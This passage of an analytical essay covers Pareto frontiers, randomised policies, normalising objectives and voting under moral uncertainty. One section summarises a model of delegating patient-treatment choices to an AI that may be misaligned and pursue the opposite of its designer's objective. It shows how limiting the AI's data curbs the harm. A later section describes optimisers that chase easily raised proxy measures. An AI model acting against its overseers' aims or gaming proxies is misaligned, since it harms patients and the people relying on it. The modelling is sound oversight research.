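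The borderline exponential case is more sensitive. *Flood risk estimation via geometric extremal graphical models* (2026) gives the boundary for exponential qualities that are linked in the way correlated normal variables are. With correlation ρ, and with scores divided by ln n so that the best score on each quality is close to 1, the boundary is

(x + y − 2ρ√(xy))/(1 − ρ²) = 1.

An even compromise (x = y) scores (1 + ρ)/2 on both qualities. With no correlation this is 0.5, as on a flat frontier. A correlation of 0.5 raises the score to 0.75 and makes the frontier rounded, while a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 0.25 and makes the frontier dented. The shape of the frontier in niplav's simulation therefore depends on its assumption that the qualities are independent. Well-run charities might be both more popular and more effective, which would favour compromise. Competition can have the opposite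 effect because, as one commenter points out, other people may already have taken the projects that do well on both measures, leaving a dented frontier among the remaining projects.

An overall correlation is also a poor guide to the very best options. *Geometric criteria for identifying extremal dependence and flexible modeling via additive mixtures* (2025) contrasts two ways of linking variables. Extreme values tend to occur together under the "logistic" kind, but not under the kind found in normal variables, at least in the limit of ever more extreme values. Fat tails put compromises at a disadvantage when the best option on one quality is usually ordinary on the other, but if the extremes occur together, a single option may be outstanding on both.

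The difference between thin-tailed and fat-tailed cases grows with the number of options. By the percentile calculation, the compromise is worth 55% of the extreme among 100 options with normally distributed scores, and 35% if the scores are lognormal. With 100 million options, these figures become 66% and 15%. The frontier's shape also depends on how spread out the scores are. The lognormal figures assume that the logarithm of the score has a standard deviation of 1. If it is 0.1, the compromise among 10,000 options scores 1.26 on both qualities and the extremes are about (1.45, 1) and (1, 1.45), which makes the frontier rounded. The theorem about fat tails describes very long lists, and a real list may be too short for the tail to matter.

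In short lists, chance also leaves small dents between neighbouring options, even when the underlying shape is rounded. *Multi-criteria Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis* (2011) analyses n options with two independent, uniformly distributed scores. On average, about ln n of them are Pareto-optimal, which is nine out of 10,000. The paper proves that weighted sums can select between one half and five sixths of these as n grows, and its experiments put the share near 0.7. So no weighted sum can select about three in ten of the Pareto-optimal options, although the frontier as a whole strongly favours compromise.

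### Delegating to an AI that may be misaligned

Uncertainty about an agent's motives can also produce a flat frontier. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) models a designer who can let an AI decide which patients receive a risky treatment. Treating a patient who benefits is worth 1, treating one who does not is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The AI has either the same objective as the designer or the exact opposite. The designer fixes the share of patients to treat, and the AI picks the patients.

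The frontier here consists of pairs of best-case and worst-case payoffs. In the best case, the AI is aligned and its data identify exactly who will benefit. In the worst case, the data are just as informative but the AI is misaligned. Suppose four ninths of patients would benefit and the designer allows the AI to treat a share r of all patients, where r is at most four ninths. An aligned AI treats only patients who would benefit, for a payoff of r, while a misaligned AI treats only patients who would not, for a payoff of −r. Raising the best-case payoff therefore lowers the worst-case payoff by the same amount, so the frontier is a straight line of slope −1.

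If the designer puts weight h on the worst case and 1 − h on the best, the weighted sum is (1 − 2h)r. The designer should therefore give the AI its full quota of four ninths if h is below one half, and treat nobody if h is above one half. The calculation has the same form as the one for flourishing lives and negative utilitarianism, because a fully misaligned AI has the opposite objective to the designer's. Fudenberg and Liang prove that the slope is −1 for any mix of patient groups. Limiting the treatment rate reduces exposure to the AI but doesn't improve the tradeoff between the best and worst cases.

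Limiting what the AI can learn about patients improves the available tradeoffs. Suppose the designer removes or coarsens data so that at least one third of any set of patients the AI can single out would benefit from treatment. The AI may still identify some patients who are certain to benefit, but it can no longer find a set who would all be harmed. The best treatment rate falls to one sixth. An aligned AI then earns 1/6, and a misaligned one loses only 1/18, because one third of the patients it treats benefit anyway. With a weight of 5/8 on the worst case, this arrangement is worth 1/36, compared with 0 for ignoring the AI and −1/9 for giving it unrestricted data and its full quota.

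The minimum share of one third is the best choice for that weight. In general, if a fraction p of patients would benefit and p is below one half, the best minimum is

1 − √((1 − p)/(2h)).

In the example, this formula applies when h is between about 0.28 and 0.90. Below that range the designer should leave the data unrestricted, and above it should ignore the AI. Within the range, a small change in the weight produces a small change in the restriction, as on any smoothly rounded frontier. The restriction works because it hinders a misaligned AI more than an aligned one. If most patients would benefit from treatment, the designer should do the reverse and limit how confidently the AI can identify patients who will benefit, while still letting it identify those who won't.

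With several groups of patients, the designer can also rely on the AI for some and not others. If the limits on data are fixed and give the groups different slopes, the combined frontier has corners, and at each one the designer relies on the AI for one more group. If the designer can choose the limits as well, then as the weight on the worst case rises, the designer keeps relying on the AI longest for the groups whose success rates are closest to one half. In Fudenberg and Liang's example, three age groups have success rates of 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10. Their formulas imply that the designer stops relying on the AI for the 1/10 group when the weight on the worst case reaches 0.56, for the 7/10 group at 0.71 and for the 4/9 group at 0.90.

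An earlier version of the model, in Fudenberg and Liang (2025), had no fixed treatment rate. The AI reported how patients' characteristics related to their need for treatment, and the designer acted on the report. When close to half of a group needed treatment, a misaligned AI had more ways to lie, and the frontier had a corner, called a "hedge point", between full trust and full distrust. Both versions assume that the AI is either completely aligned with the designer or completely opposed. The 2026 paper leaves open whether the straight frontier would curve if the AI's objective were a mixture of the designer's and something else.

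## Frontiers in sequential decisions and the effect of randomising

An agent such as Armstrong's robot makes many decisions in a row, and each one affects which choices come next. The standard model of such a problem is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of states, actions, rewards, a starting state and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each state after taking a given action in the current one. The robot's states are its three squares, and its actions are to stay, move left or move right. If the process has no fixed end, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 keeps the total reward finite. A reward t turns from now then counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one.

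A *stationary* policy applies the same rule every time the agent is in a given state, and a *deterministic* policy never chooses actions at random. "Stay on the left" is both. "Switch halfway" is deterministic but not stationary, because what the robot does on the left square depends on which turn it is.

### Occupancy measures

The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

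μ(s, a) = Σ γ^t · P(the agent is in state s and takes action a on turn t),

where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot starts on the left square. If it always stays there, it spends 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 discounted turns on the left. If it leaves for the right at once, it spends 1 discounted turn on the left, 0.9 in the centre and 8.1 on the right. The total is 10 for every policy, so policies differ only in how they distribute ten discounted turns among the states and actions.

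The expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of μ(s, a) times the reward for taking action a in state s. The robot's two policies have the value vectors (10, 0) and (1, 8.1). Ramachandran and Amir relied on the fact that, for a fixed policy, the expected return is linear in the rewards. For fixed rewards, it is also linear in the occupancy measure, and this determines the shape of the frontier.

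An occupancy measure cannot contain negative numbers, and the discounted time in each state must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the discounted flow into it. If the robot leaves at once, the flow into the right square is 0.9 from the centre and 8.1 from staying put, and 0.9 × (0.9 + 8.1) is 8.1, which is the discounted time spent there. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that any list of numbers meeting these linear conditions is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy. That policy's probability of taking action a in state s is μ(s, a) divided by the total for state s.

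With finitely many states and actions, the conditions define a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners. The corners are the occupancy measures of stationary deterministic policies. Value vectors depend linearly on occupancy measures, so the achievable set is also a convex polytope, and each of its corners is the value vector of a deterministic policy. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves the corresponding result for tasks with a fixed number of steps. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) proves it for the long-run average cost per turn.

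If the agent may randomise, the frontier of a finite sequential problem never bends inward. With two objectives, it is a chain of straight edges that get steeper from left to right, and whatever the weights, some corner maximises the weighted sum. Eight states with seven actions each allow about 5.8 million deterministic policies, so the edges can be short enough to look like a smooth curve.

The discounted robot's frontier is a single edge from (10, 0) to (1, 8.1), and switching sides later gives a score on that edge. In the 100-turn version, switching halfway scored (50, 49), slightly below the line between the two ends. A robot that tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to stay or leave at once has an expected score of (50.5, 49). This is half a turn more than switching halfway, because the robot crosses the centre in only half of the runs.

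### Four policies and a fifth

Suppose the gates of the dam follow a separate rule in winter, spring and autumn, and the seasons do not affect one another. The current rules favour irrigation and score 10 on irrigation and 0 on flood safety. A more cautious rule in winter would lower irrigation by 2 points and raise flood safety by 5. In spring it would lower irrigation by 3 and raise flood safety by 3, and in autumn it would lower irrigation by 5 and raise flood safety by 2. This makes eight deterministic policies, four of them on the frontier. The last four columns of the table show their weighted sums at different credences in irrigation.

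| Cautious seasons | Value vector | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 0) | 8.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Winter | (8, 5) | 7.4 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Winter and spring | (5, 8) | 5.6 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| All three | (0, 10) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |

Each policy is the best at some credence p in irrigation. The optimizer should adopt the cautious winter rule if 5(1 − p) exceeds 2p, so the optimum switches at p = 5/7. The same calculation gives 1/2 for spring and 2/7 for autumn. At credences between 2/7 and 5/7, the best policy is one of the two in the middle. Both are vertices, but they are also compromises, since they achieve at least half of the maximum on each objective.

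The frontier is rounded because the tradeoff between irrigation and flood safety differs by season, and the most favourable trade comes first. Caution in winter adds 2.5 points of flood safety for each point of irrigation lost, while caution in autumn adds only 0.4. Armstrong's robot can trade left turns for right turns at only one rate, so its frontier is a single edge.

Now suppose the district could instead buy an automatic controller that scores (6, 6). None of the four policies dominates it, since each scores below 6 on one objective, but maximising the weighted sum never selects it. The controller's weighted sum is 6 at every credence, while the best of the four policies always reaches at least 6.5, with the minimum at equal credences. Tossing a fair coin between the two middle policies yields (6.5, 6.5), which dominates the controller. Any lottery that gives each of them a chance between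 one third and two thirds is at least as good as the controller on both objectives.

### What randomising adds

If an agent follows one policy with probability p and another otherwise, its expected scores lie on the straight line between the two policies' value vectors. Randomising therefore fills any dent in the frontier with a straight edge. For example, on the dented frontier with q = 0.5 in the family x^q + y^q = 1, the even compromise scores (0.25, 0.25), while a coin toss between the two ends has an expected score of (0.5, 0.5).

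The weighted sum of a mixture of two policies never exceeds the larger of the two policies' weighted sums, because it is an average of them. If the two are equal, every mixture ties with both. Randomising therefore enlarges the achievable set without raising the highest weighted sum.

As on any flat frontier, adjusting the weights cannot single out a point in the middle of an edge. Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend Chebyshev scalarization, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall and can pick out such points.

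Randomising has a clearer use when an agent must meet a separate target on each objective. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025) describes a commuter who wants a short average journey and a high chance of reaching work within 40 time units. The commuter can cycle or try the train, which a strike often delays. No deterministic plan gives a better than 90% chance of arriving on time while keeping the expected journey below 27 time units. Choosing at random between always trying the train and trying it twice before cycling can achieve both.

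Main and Randour prove that, for a broad class of problems, the only reason to randomise is to balance objectives. If an agent ranks its objectives strictly and uses the second only to break ties in the first, some deterministic plan does at least as well as any randomised one. They also prove that, with d objectives, a lottery over at most d + 1 deterministic plans can produce any achievable value vector. Luo and Pappas lower this number to d for points on the frontier in their setting. With two objectives, two plans are enough, because every frontier point is a vertex or lies on an edge between two vertices.

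### The same expectation from different runs

A coin toss between the two extreme gate policies has an expected score of (5, 5), but each run scores either (10, 0) or (0, 10), so the district ends up with either an unprotected shore or dry farms. The automatic controller scores (6, 6) every time. Whether such a coin toss is fair to both objectives is a separate dispute in social choice theory.

How far each run strays from the average depends on when the agent randomises. Main and Randour use *mixing* to mean drawing a deterministic plan at the start and keeping to it. An agent can also make a fresh random choice at every step. Kuhn's theorem shows that each method can reproduce the other's expected scores.

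For example, if the discounted robot tosses a coin between staying on the left and leaving at once, its expected score is (5.5, 4.05). Averaging the two occupancy measures and converting the result back into a stationary policy gives a different rule, under which the robot leaves the left square with probability 1/11 each turn, then goes to the right square and stays there. The expected score is the same, but the runs are less extreme. In the median run, the robot leaves after eight turns and scores about (5.7, 3.9).

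Randomising in several states at once can waste time. If the robot takes the left-seeking policy's action with probability one half on every square, and the right-seeking policy's action otherwise, it wanders back and forth through the centre and its expected score is only (4.4, 2.5). *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) proves that blending two deterministic policies in this way produces a straight line of value vectors if they differ in only one state, but almost never does if they differ in more.

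For processes that run indefinitely, Luo and Pappas analyse an agent that chooses at random between two policies each time it returns to the one state where they differ. Each return starts a new, independent cycle, so the agent's long-run average approaches the expected balance between the policies. The probability of choosing each policy has to account for the length of its cycles. If the first policy returns to the state every two turns on average and the second every eight, the agent must choose the first at 80% of its visits to spend half its time on each.

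This kind of averaging requires the agent to face the same choice repeatedly. The gates could alternate between the two middle policies from year to year and average (6.5, 6.5) without any randomness. Jackson's doctor treats the patient only once, so the doctor cannot alternate.

### Tracing the frontier from vertex to vertex

Researchers have usually mapped a frontier by solving the weighted-sum problem for many weights and collecting the results. This wastes effort because many weights lead to the same vertex. Li and colleagues avoid searching over weights by using the fact that neighbouring vertices almost always come from policies that differ in a single state. Exceptions require an exact coincidence in the rewards or transition probabilities.

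Their algorithm solves one weighted-sum problem to find a first vertex. It then evaluates every deterministic policy that changes the action in one state and discards any that another of these policies dominates. Among the rest, it finds those that share an edge or face of the frontier with the current vertex. It repeats this from each new vertex until none remain.

In the dam example, weights of 60% and 40% give the winter-only policy, (8, 5), as the first vertex. Changing the policy in one season gives (10, 0), (5, 8) or (3, 7). The algorithm discards (3, 7) because (5, 8) dominates it, and keeps the other two as neighbours. From (5, 8) it finds (0, 10), which completes the frontier.

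With eight states and seven actions, each vertex has only 48 such variants, compared with 5.8 million deterministic policies. Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on problems with three objectives, five or eight states and five to seven actions, and it found every face of the true frontier. The running time of a method that examined every deterministic policy grew exponentially with the number of actions. In tests with four objectives, the algorithm scaled better than optimistic linear support, an established method that solves a new weighted-sum problem for every vertex. The algorithm requires complete knowledge of the rewards and transition probabilities, which an agent that learns by trial and error does not have.

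Luo and Pappas extended the approach to long-run averages and applied it to a sensor that sends measurements over an unreliable channel. More frequent transmissions make the receiver's estimates more accurate but use more energy. Every vertex of the frontier is a threshold rule, under which the sensor transmits once a certain time has passed since its last successful update. Neighbouring vertices have neighbouring thresholds, so stepping through the thresholds gives the whole frontier without solving any optimisation problems. In one version, the same threshold was optimal for every penalty per transmission between 108.7 and 178.1.

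### Where the polytope picture fails

The polytope result assumes that the agent may randomise, which is not always acceptable. Grand-Clément notes that a doctor, for example, may find it hard to justify choosing a treatment by chance. If the dam's managers rule out lotteries and alternation, the controller at (6, 6) becomes Pareto-optimal but remains unsupported, because it lies in a dent in the frontier. Qiu and colleagues prove that, under such a restriction, positive weights still select only Pareto-optimal policies but may miss some of them.

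*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) shows the effect in small simulated environments. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and takes the best one, failed to find the policies in dents in the frontier when it maximised weighted sums, even with 11 sets of weights. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of undominated value vectors instead of a single number, found most of them. In one experiment it also settled sooner, after 60,000 steps compared with more than 150,000. Besides missing the policies in dents, the weighted-sum learner also sometimes lost good policies it had found earlier in training.

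Large problems require approximation, usually by a neural network that takes the weights as input and produces a policy. The polytope describes what all possible policies can achieve, but training may reach only part of it. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that weighted sums can in theory recover every frontier point, but identifies structural problems with using them as the training signal for proximal policy optimisation. This common method limits how far each update can change the policy.

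*GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that take weights on the objectives as an input, contains problems in which the trained agent settles on locally good solutions and misses whole regions of the frontier. If one objective rarely gives a reward, training may also miss that objective's extreme and produce poorer compromises. Because training may have missed the compromises, a trained agent's extreme behaviour is weak evidence that the true frontier is flat.

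The analysis also changes if the hypotheses disagree about how the world works as well as what is valuable. An example from Grand-Clément amounts to a choice between two buttons. Under the first hypothesis, button A ends the task with a return of 1 and button B does nothing. Under the second, button B ends the task with a return of 4 and button A does nothing. Each turn of delay halves the return.

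An agent that presses a random button every turn has expected returns of (0.67, 2.67) under the two hypotheses. Pressing B and then, if nothing happens, A gives (0.5, 4), and the reverse order gives (1, 2). Both orders use the fact that a dead button reveals which hypothesis is right. A stationary policy can't use this information because its choices don't depend on which buttons the agent has already tried. With equal credences, the best stationary policy has an expected return of 2, compared with 2.25 for pressing B and then A.

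The value vectors that policies can achieve, including policies with memory, still form a convex set, but finding the best policy can be hard. If only the rewards are uncertain, maximising the weighted sum is an ordinary single-objective problem with averaged rewards. If the transitions differ between hypotheses, the problem is NP-hard even with two equally weighted hypotheses, so no algorithm can solve every case quickly unless P = NP.

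### Learning before specialising

Armstrong's robot would gain a lot if it learned partway through which objective was right, but an agent may have to use some of its turns to find out. Suppose an agent has 100 turns to divide between two tasks, with 51% credence that the first is the right one. Each turn on the right task scores 1, and a five-turn test reveals which task that is. The agent's expected score is 51 if it works on the first task throughout, whereas it scores 95 if it runs the test first.

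Testing first has the value vector (95, 95), because the agent scores 95 whichever task is the right one. Without the test, the frontier is a straight line from (100, 0) to (0, 100), so the test adds a vertex far above it. This vertex is in the same position as the safe drug in Jackson's example and has the same threshold, so the agent should run the test unless its credence that one task is right is above 95%. After the test, the agent still spends all of its remaining time on a single task. A coin toss also leads to a single task, but its expected score is only 50 because it picks the wrong task half of the time.

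An agent may not need a separate test if it can see its own rewards. Grand-Clément describes an agent that chooses between two actions every turn, one of which always earns 1 and the other always 0. If it cannot see the rewards, the most it can guarantee is an average of one half per turn, by choosing at random. With γ = 0.9, this comes to 5. If it can see them, it can guess once and then repeat the action or switch, for an expected return of

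1/2 + γ/(1 − γ),

which is 9.5. The polytope result for uncertain rewards assumes that the agent observes states and actions but not the rewards it receives. Once rewards or test results are visible, the agent's observations depend on which objective is right, as they do with the two buttons.

Learning can be worthwhile even if it is slow or unreliable. If the test is perfect, an agent with 51% credence in the first task should be willing to spend up to 49 of its 100 turns on it. If the test takes five turns but is sometimes wrong, following its result is worth 95 times the probability that the result is correct. This is more than the 51 expected from choosing the first task without testing, as long as the test is right more than about 54% of the time. An agent that starts with 80% credence in one task has less to gain and needs the test to be right more than 84% of the time.

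## Putting objectives on a common scale, and voting when there is none

The weighted sum adds scores from different objectives, so its recommendations depend on the units of those scores. Multiplying the first of two objectives by a constant k changes the sum to

pkV₁ + (1 − p)V₂.

Dividing by pk + 1 − p leaves the ranking of policies unchanged and makes the weights add up to 1 again. The first objective's weight is then

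p′ = pk/(pk + 1 − p).

Multiplying an objective by k therefore has the same effect as multiplying its credence odds, p/(1 − p), by k. For example, an objective with 20% credence has odds of 0.25. If a programmer records its scores in millimetres instead of centimetres, the scores become ten times larger, the effective odds rise to 2.5, and the optimizer acts as if the credence were 71%.

Suppose the first objective has 60% credence and the second objective's scores are doubled. This has the same effect on the optimum as lowering the first objective's credence to 43%. On a flat frontier from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the optimum jumps from the first end to the second, because the first objective now needs more than 67% credence to be favored, up from 50%. Raising the second objective's scores by only 10% would not move the optimum. On the quarter circle, doubling them moves the optimum from (0.83,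 0.55) to (0.60, 0.80) in the original units, and a 10% increase moves it to (0.81, 0.59). Changing the units cannot remove a dent in a frontier, so a weighted sum still cannot select a point there.

### Objectives that are easy to increase

Objectives can also differ in scale because some are easier to increase than others. *When Goodharting is optimal* warns that maximizing a weighted sum diverts effort to the easy ones. For example, giving people flourishing lives is hard, but raising a variable that is supposed to record how well their lives are going may be easy.

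Suppose there are 20 candidate objectives with 5% credence each. Spending all resources on one objective earns 10 points, except for one easy objective that earns 100. Weighted by credence, the easy objective is worth 5 points and each of the others 0.5. On a flat frontier, the optimizer spends everything on the easy objective, which has a 95% chance of being wrong.

Armstrong compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. In a long list of candidate objectives, a few will be unusually easy to increase, and the optimizer will focus on those that are not too improbable. It can neglect the right objective even if that objective is no harder to increase than average.

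Moral theories can differ in scale in the same way. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, also by Armstrong, considers an agent that is unsure whether average or total welfare matters. Suppose it can create either one person with a welfare of 10 or a thousand people with a welfare of 1 each. If it has 99% credence in average welfare and 1% in total welfare, the single person has an expected score of 10 and the thousand people have 10.99, so total welfare determines the choice despite its low credence because its scores are larger.

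Armstrong proposes *normalisation*, rescaling each objective before adding them. If we divide each of the 20 objectives by its highest achievable score, each contributes at most 0.05 after weighting, and the easy one loses its advantage. But on a flat frontier, the slightest lead in credence would still decide the outcome.

### Range and variance

Range normalisation sets every objective's worst score to 0 and its best to 1:

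(V − V_min)/(V_max − V_min).

Variance normalisation subtracts the mean score μ and divides by the standard deviation σ, which measures how far scores typically lie from the mean:

(V − μ)/σ.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, favour normalising by variance. In their example, Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in a theory that forbids all lying. Under range normalisation, a single lie counts as much as the whole difference between those extremes, so Sophie must not lie to a murderer, even to save her family.

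As a smaller example, suppose we normalise over 100 possible policies. An outcome objective gives 49 of them a score of 1, another 49 a score of −1, and the last two scores of 10 and −10. An honesty objective gives the 50 honest policies a score of 1 and the rest 0. The agent has 80% credence in the outcome objective and must choose between a lie that scores 1 on outcomes and an honest answer that scores −1.

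| Normalisation | Lie's gain on outcomes | Lie's loss on honesty | Weighted difference | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.08 − 0.20 = −0.12 | Honest answer |
| Variance | 1.16 | 2.00 | 0.93 − 0.40 = 0.53 | Lie |

Range normalisation assumes that the distance from worst to best matters equally under every objective. It ignores how the scores in between are distributed, so two rare extremes shrink the differences between ordinary outcomes. Variance normalisation assumes that objectives have equal influence when their scores are equally spread out. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues justify this geometrically. An objective that scores every option the same has no influence on the choice, and an objective's standard deviation measures its distance from the nearest objective of that kind.

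Computing the variance also requires a probability for each option. Armstrong points out that adding a duplicate of an existing policy changes the variance but not the range. Irrelevant information can have the same effect. Suppose an agent chooses between two options that score 0 and 1 on some objective, so the standard deviation is 0.5. If the agent will first see whether a document's ink is blue or black, each with probability one half, it has four policies, because its choice can depend on the colour. Their expected scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the standard deviation falls to 0.35. The objective's weight then rises by 41% relative to objectives that depend on other choices. Averaging the variance over separate decisions, instead of computing it over whole policies, avoids this particular problem.

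Another option is to equalise, across objectives, the difference in value between a random policy and the best one. Armstrong finds this the most appealing, but concedes in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* that "random policy" is poorly defined. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object that the method treats mirror-image theories unequally, favouring those with a few terrible options over those with a few excellent ones.

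A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposed giving an extra dollar the same value under every theory, then found a flaw. If a theory's score is the logarithm of the money spent on it, spending less makes the next dollar more valuable under that theory. The normalisation then lowers the theory's weight, so the theory receives still less money, until it receives none. Logarithmic returns usually favour a compromise, but this normalisation produces an extreme.

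### Moral theories in a gridworld

Ecoffet and Lehman brought these ideas into reinforcement learning, in what they describe as the first concrete implementation of moral uncertainty. Their candidate objectives are moral theories. Each theory i has a credence Cᵢ and a reward function, which philosophers call its *choiceworthiness*. They call maximising the credence-weighted sum of these functions *maximising expected choiceworthiness*.

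Ecoffet and Lehman tested this rule and two voting methods on small grids based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent intervenes. X varied between 1 and 10 during training. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only harm the agent causes and rates pushing someone as worse than diverting the trolley.

| Outcome | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
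|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, so the trolley hits X people | −X | 0 |
| Divert the trolley into one person (classic version) | −1 | −1 |
| Divert the trolley into two people (double version) | −2 | −1 |
| Push a large man onto the track (double version) | −1 | −4 |
| Trigger a "doomsday" (doomsday version) | −300 | −10 |

In the classic trolley problem, maximising expected choiceworthiness diverts the trolley if the credence in utilitarianism exceeds 1/X, where X is the number of people on the main track. For five people, the threshold is 20%. Multiplying the deontological scores by ten leaves deontology's preferences unchanged but raises the threshold to 71%. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that there is any fact about which scale is right, so they turn to voting.

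### Nash voting and its two flaws

In *Nash voting*, each theory is represented by a separate learner with a fixed budget of votes for the episode. At every step, the learner can vote for or against each action with any strength up to what remains of its budget. The agent weights each learner's votes by the credence of its theory and takes the action with the highest total. Each learner trains to maximise its own theory's score, and training aims at a Nash equilibrium, where no learner can gain by changing only its own votes. A theory's influence then depends on its credence, not on the units of its scores.

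In the classic trolley problem, the theory with the higher credence won regardless of the value of X. Ecoffet and Lehman call this *Stakes Insensitivity*. It happens because the learners vote tactically, casting whatever votes are most effective instead of reporting how much the outcome matters. Unused votes have no value once the episode ends, so both learners use all of theirs, even if one theory barely prefers its option. In episodes with two trolley problems, where the learners did not know the second value of X in advance, they sometimes saved votes if the first problem had low stakes. This made the result partly sensitive to stakes.

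In the double version, diverting the trolley into two people is a good compromise. With ten people on the main track and scores normalised by range, pushing the man has the value vector (1, 0), diverting has (0.89, 0.75) and doing nothing has (0, 1). The frontier is strongly rounded, and a weighted sum of these scores picks the compromise at any credence in utilitarianism between about 22% and 87%. Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never picked the compromise, a flaw called *No Compromise*.

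Suppose utilitarianism has 55% credence. The utilitarian learner can use its whole voting budget to support pushing the man, for a weighted vote of 0.55. The deontological learner can cast at most 0.45 against this or for something else, so it cannot win. The utilitarian learner therefore has no reason to settle for its second choice. To test this explanation, Ecoffet and Lehman trained the learners against opponents whose theory varied at random, including an artificial theory that ranked diverting the trolley worst. With less information about their opponents, the learners could not vote as tactically, and the agent occasionally chose the compromise.

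### Variance voting

*Variance voting* prevents tactics by computing each theory's votes from its actual scores. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total score that theory i expects if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. The agent chooses the action that maximises

Σ Cᵢ(Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))/√(σᵢ² + ε),

where μᵢ(s) is the theory's average over the available actions and σᵢ² is its variance across actions, averaged over the states the agent encounters. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Ecoffet and Lehman prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the same rule results from Nash voting with a quadratic cost if learners may shift and rescale their true scores but not otherwise misreport them.

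In the classic problem, the trained agent's choice depended on the stakes. If we treat each episode as one decision, the formula favors diverting the trolley when the credence in utilitarianism is above 84% for X = 2, 57% for X = 5 and 37% for X = 10. Multiplying the deontological scores by ten doesn't change these thresholds. In the double version, the agent chose the compromise when the credences were fairly similar.

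Once the variances stop changing, variance voting is a weighted sum with weights Cᵢ/σᵢ. Its compromise in the double trolley problem therefore comes from the rounded frontier.

In the doomsday version, neither theory ever favours doomsday, but including it greatly increases the variance of the utilitarian scores and so weakens the utilitarian vote on everything else. By the formula, the credence in utilitarianism needed to divert the trolley from five people rises from 57% to about 89%. Nash voting was unaffected. Deleting options that every theory rejects would fix this example, but not one in which a third theory with a tiny credence favours doomsday. Arrow's theorem limits any repair, because it implies that any deterministic voting rule other than a dictatorship must sometimes either choose an option that every theory ranks below another or let an irrelevant option change the result.

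Another grid showed why the scores must assume the policy the agent will actually follow. To push the man, the agent first had to lie to a guard. Standard Q-learning scores each theory as if that theory will also control the next step, so it overrated the lie under utilitarianism. The agent often lied and then failed to push, which is worse than doing nothing under deontology and no better under utilitarianism. Variance voting with corrected scores avoided this, apart from rare training errors.

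These experiments are demonstrations on very small problems, with one training run for each variant. Nash voting was often unstable, and in a double trolley problem repeated within an episode it may have had no stable equilibrium. Variance voting was steadier, although Ecoffet and Lehman constructed a case where it would cycle forever.

### Later work on scales and credences

Later papers address related problems. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) combines models based on different ethical theories, and presents expected choiceworthiness as a way to avoid relying on a single principle. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023), which cites Ecoffet and Lehman, addresses theories that dominate a decision even when they have low credence. Ecoffet and Lehman left the designer to set the credences, and *Accounting for Context* (2026) addresses how to shape them.

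Ecoffet and Lehman also suggested that researchers might infer a common scale from people's judgments. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) found a limit to this in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*. In their model, a person compares two courses of action and may call them incomparable when each is better on a different objective. From such comparisons, researchers can learn the sum of the objectives' scores, but can learn the differences between the scores only up to an unknown factor c. With two objectives, a weight w on the learned scores acts like a weight of 1/2 + c(w − 1/2) on the true ones, so the true weights are unknown unless the weights are equal. If c is 0.5, for example, an intended 80:20 weighting acts like 65:35.

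### The moral parliament

Philosophers have also proposed bargaining between theories. *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009) suggests imagining a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates trade support across issues and then vote. A person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism might live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on existential risks.

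Under ordinary majority voting, a bloc with 51% of the delegates could ignore everyone else. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) therefore recommends *proportional chances voting*, where an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. Even a large majority then has a reason to offer concessions, since it would rather agree on a tolerable option than risk losing.

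A real lottery could still select an option that nearly everyone hates. Newberry and Ord, following Bostrom, stipulate that the delegates bargain and vote as if there will be a lottery, but the option with the most votes wins. In their example, Kira chooses between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has only 30% credence in theories that permit the curry, compared with 40% for the pie and 50% for the linguine. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry anyway, because no delegation strongly objects to it.

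Whether these procedures produce moderation depends on the options. Suppose two theories have credences of 60% and 40%, and the extremes score (1, 0) and (0, 1). If each side votes for its favourite, the expected scores are 0.6 and 0.4. Both sides do better with a middle option at (0.7, 0.7), so they agree on it, but bargaining fails if the middle option is at (0.3, 0.3), because both would do worse.

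| Rule | Middle option at (0.7, 0.7) | Middle option at (0.3, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of normalised scores | Middle option | First extreme |
| Nash voting | First extreme | First extreme |
| Random dictator (one theory, drawn by credence, decides) | Lottery over the extremes | Lottery over the extremes |
| Proportional chances with a real draw | Middle option | Lottery over the extremes |
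| Newberry and Ord's parliament | Middle option | First extreme |

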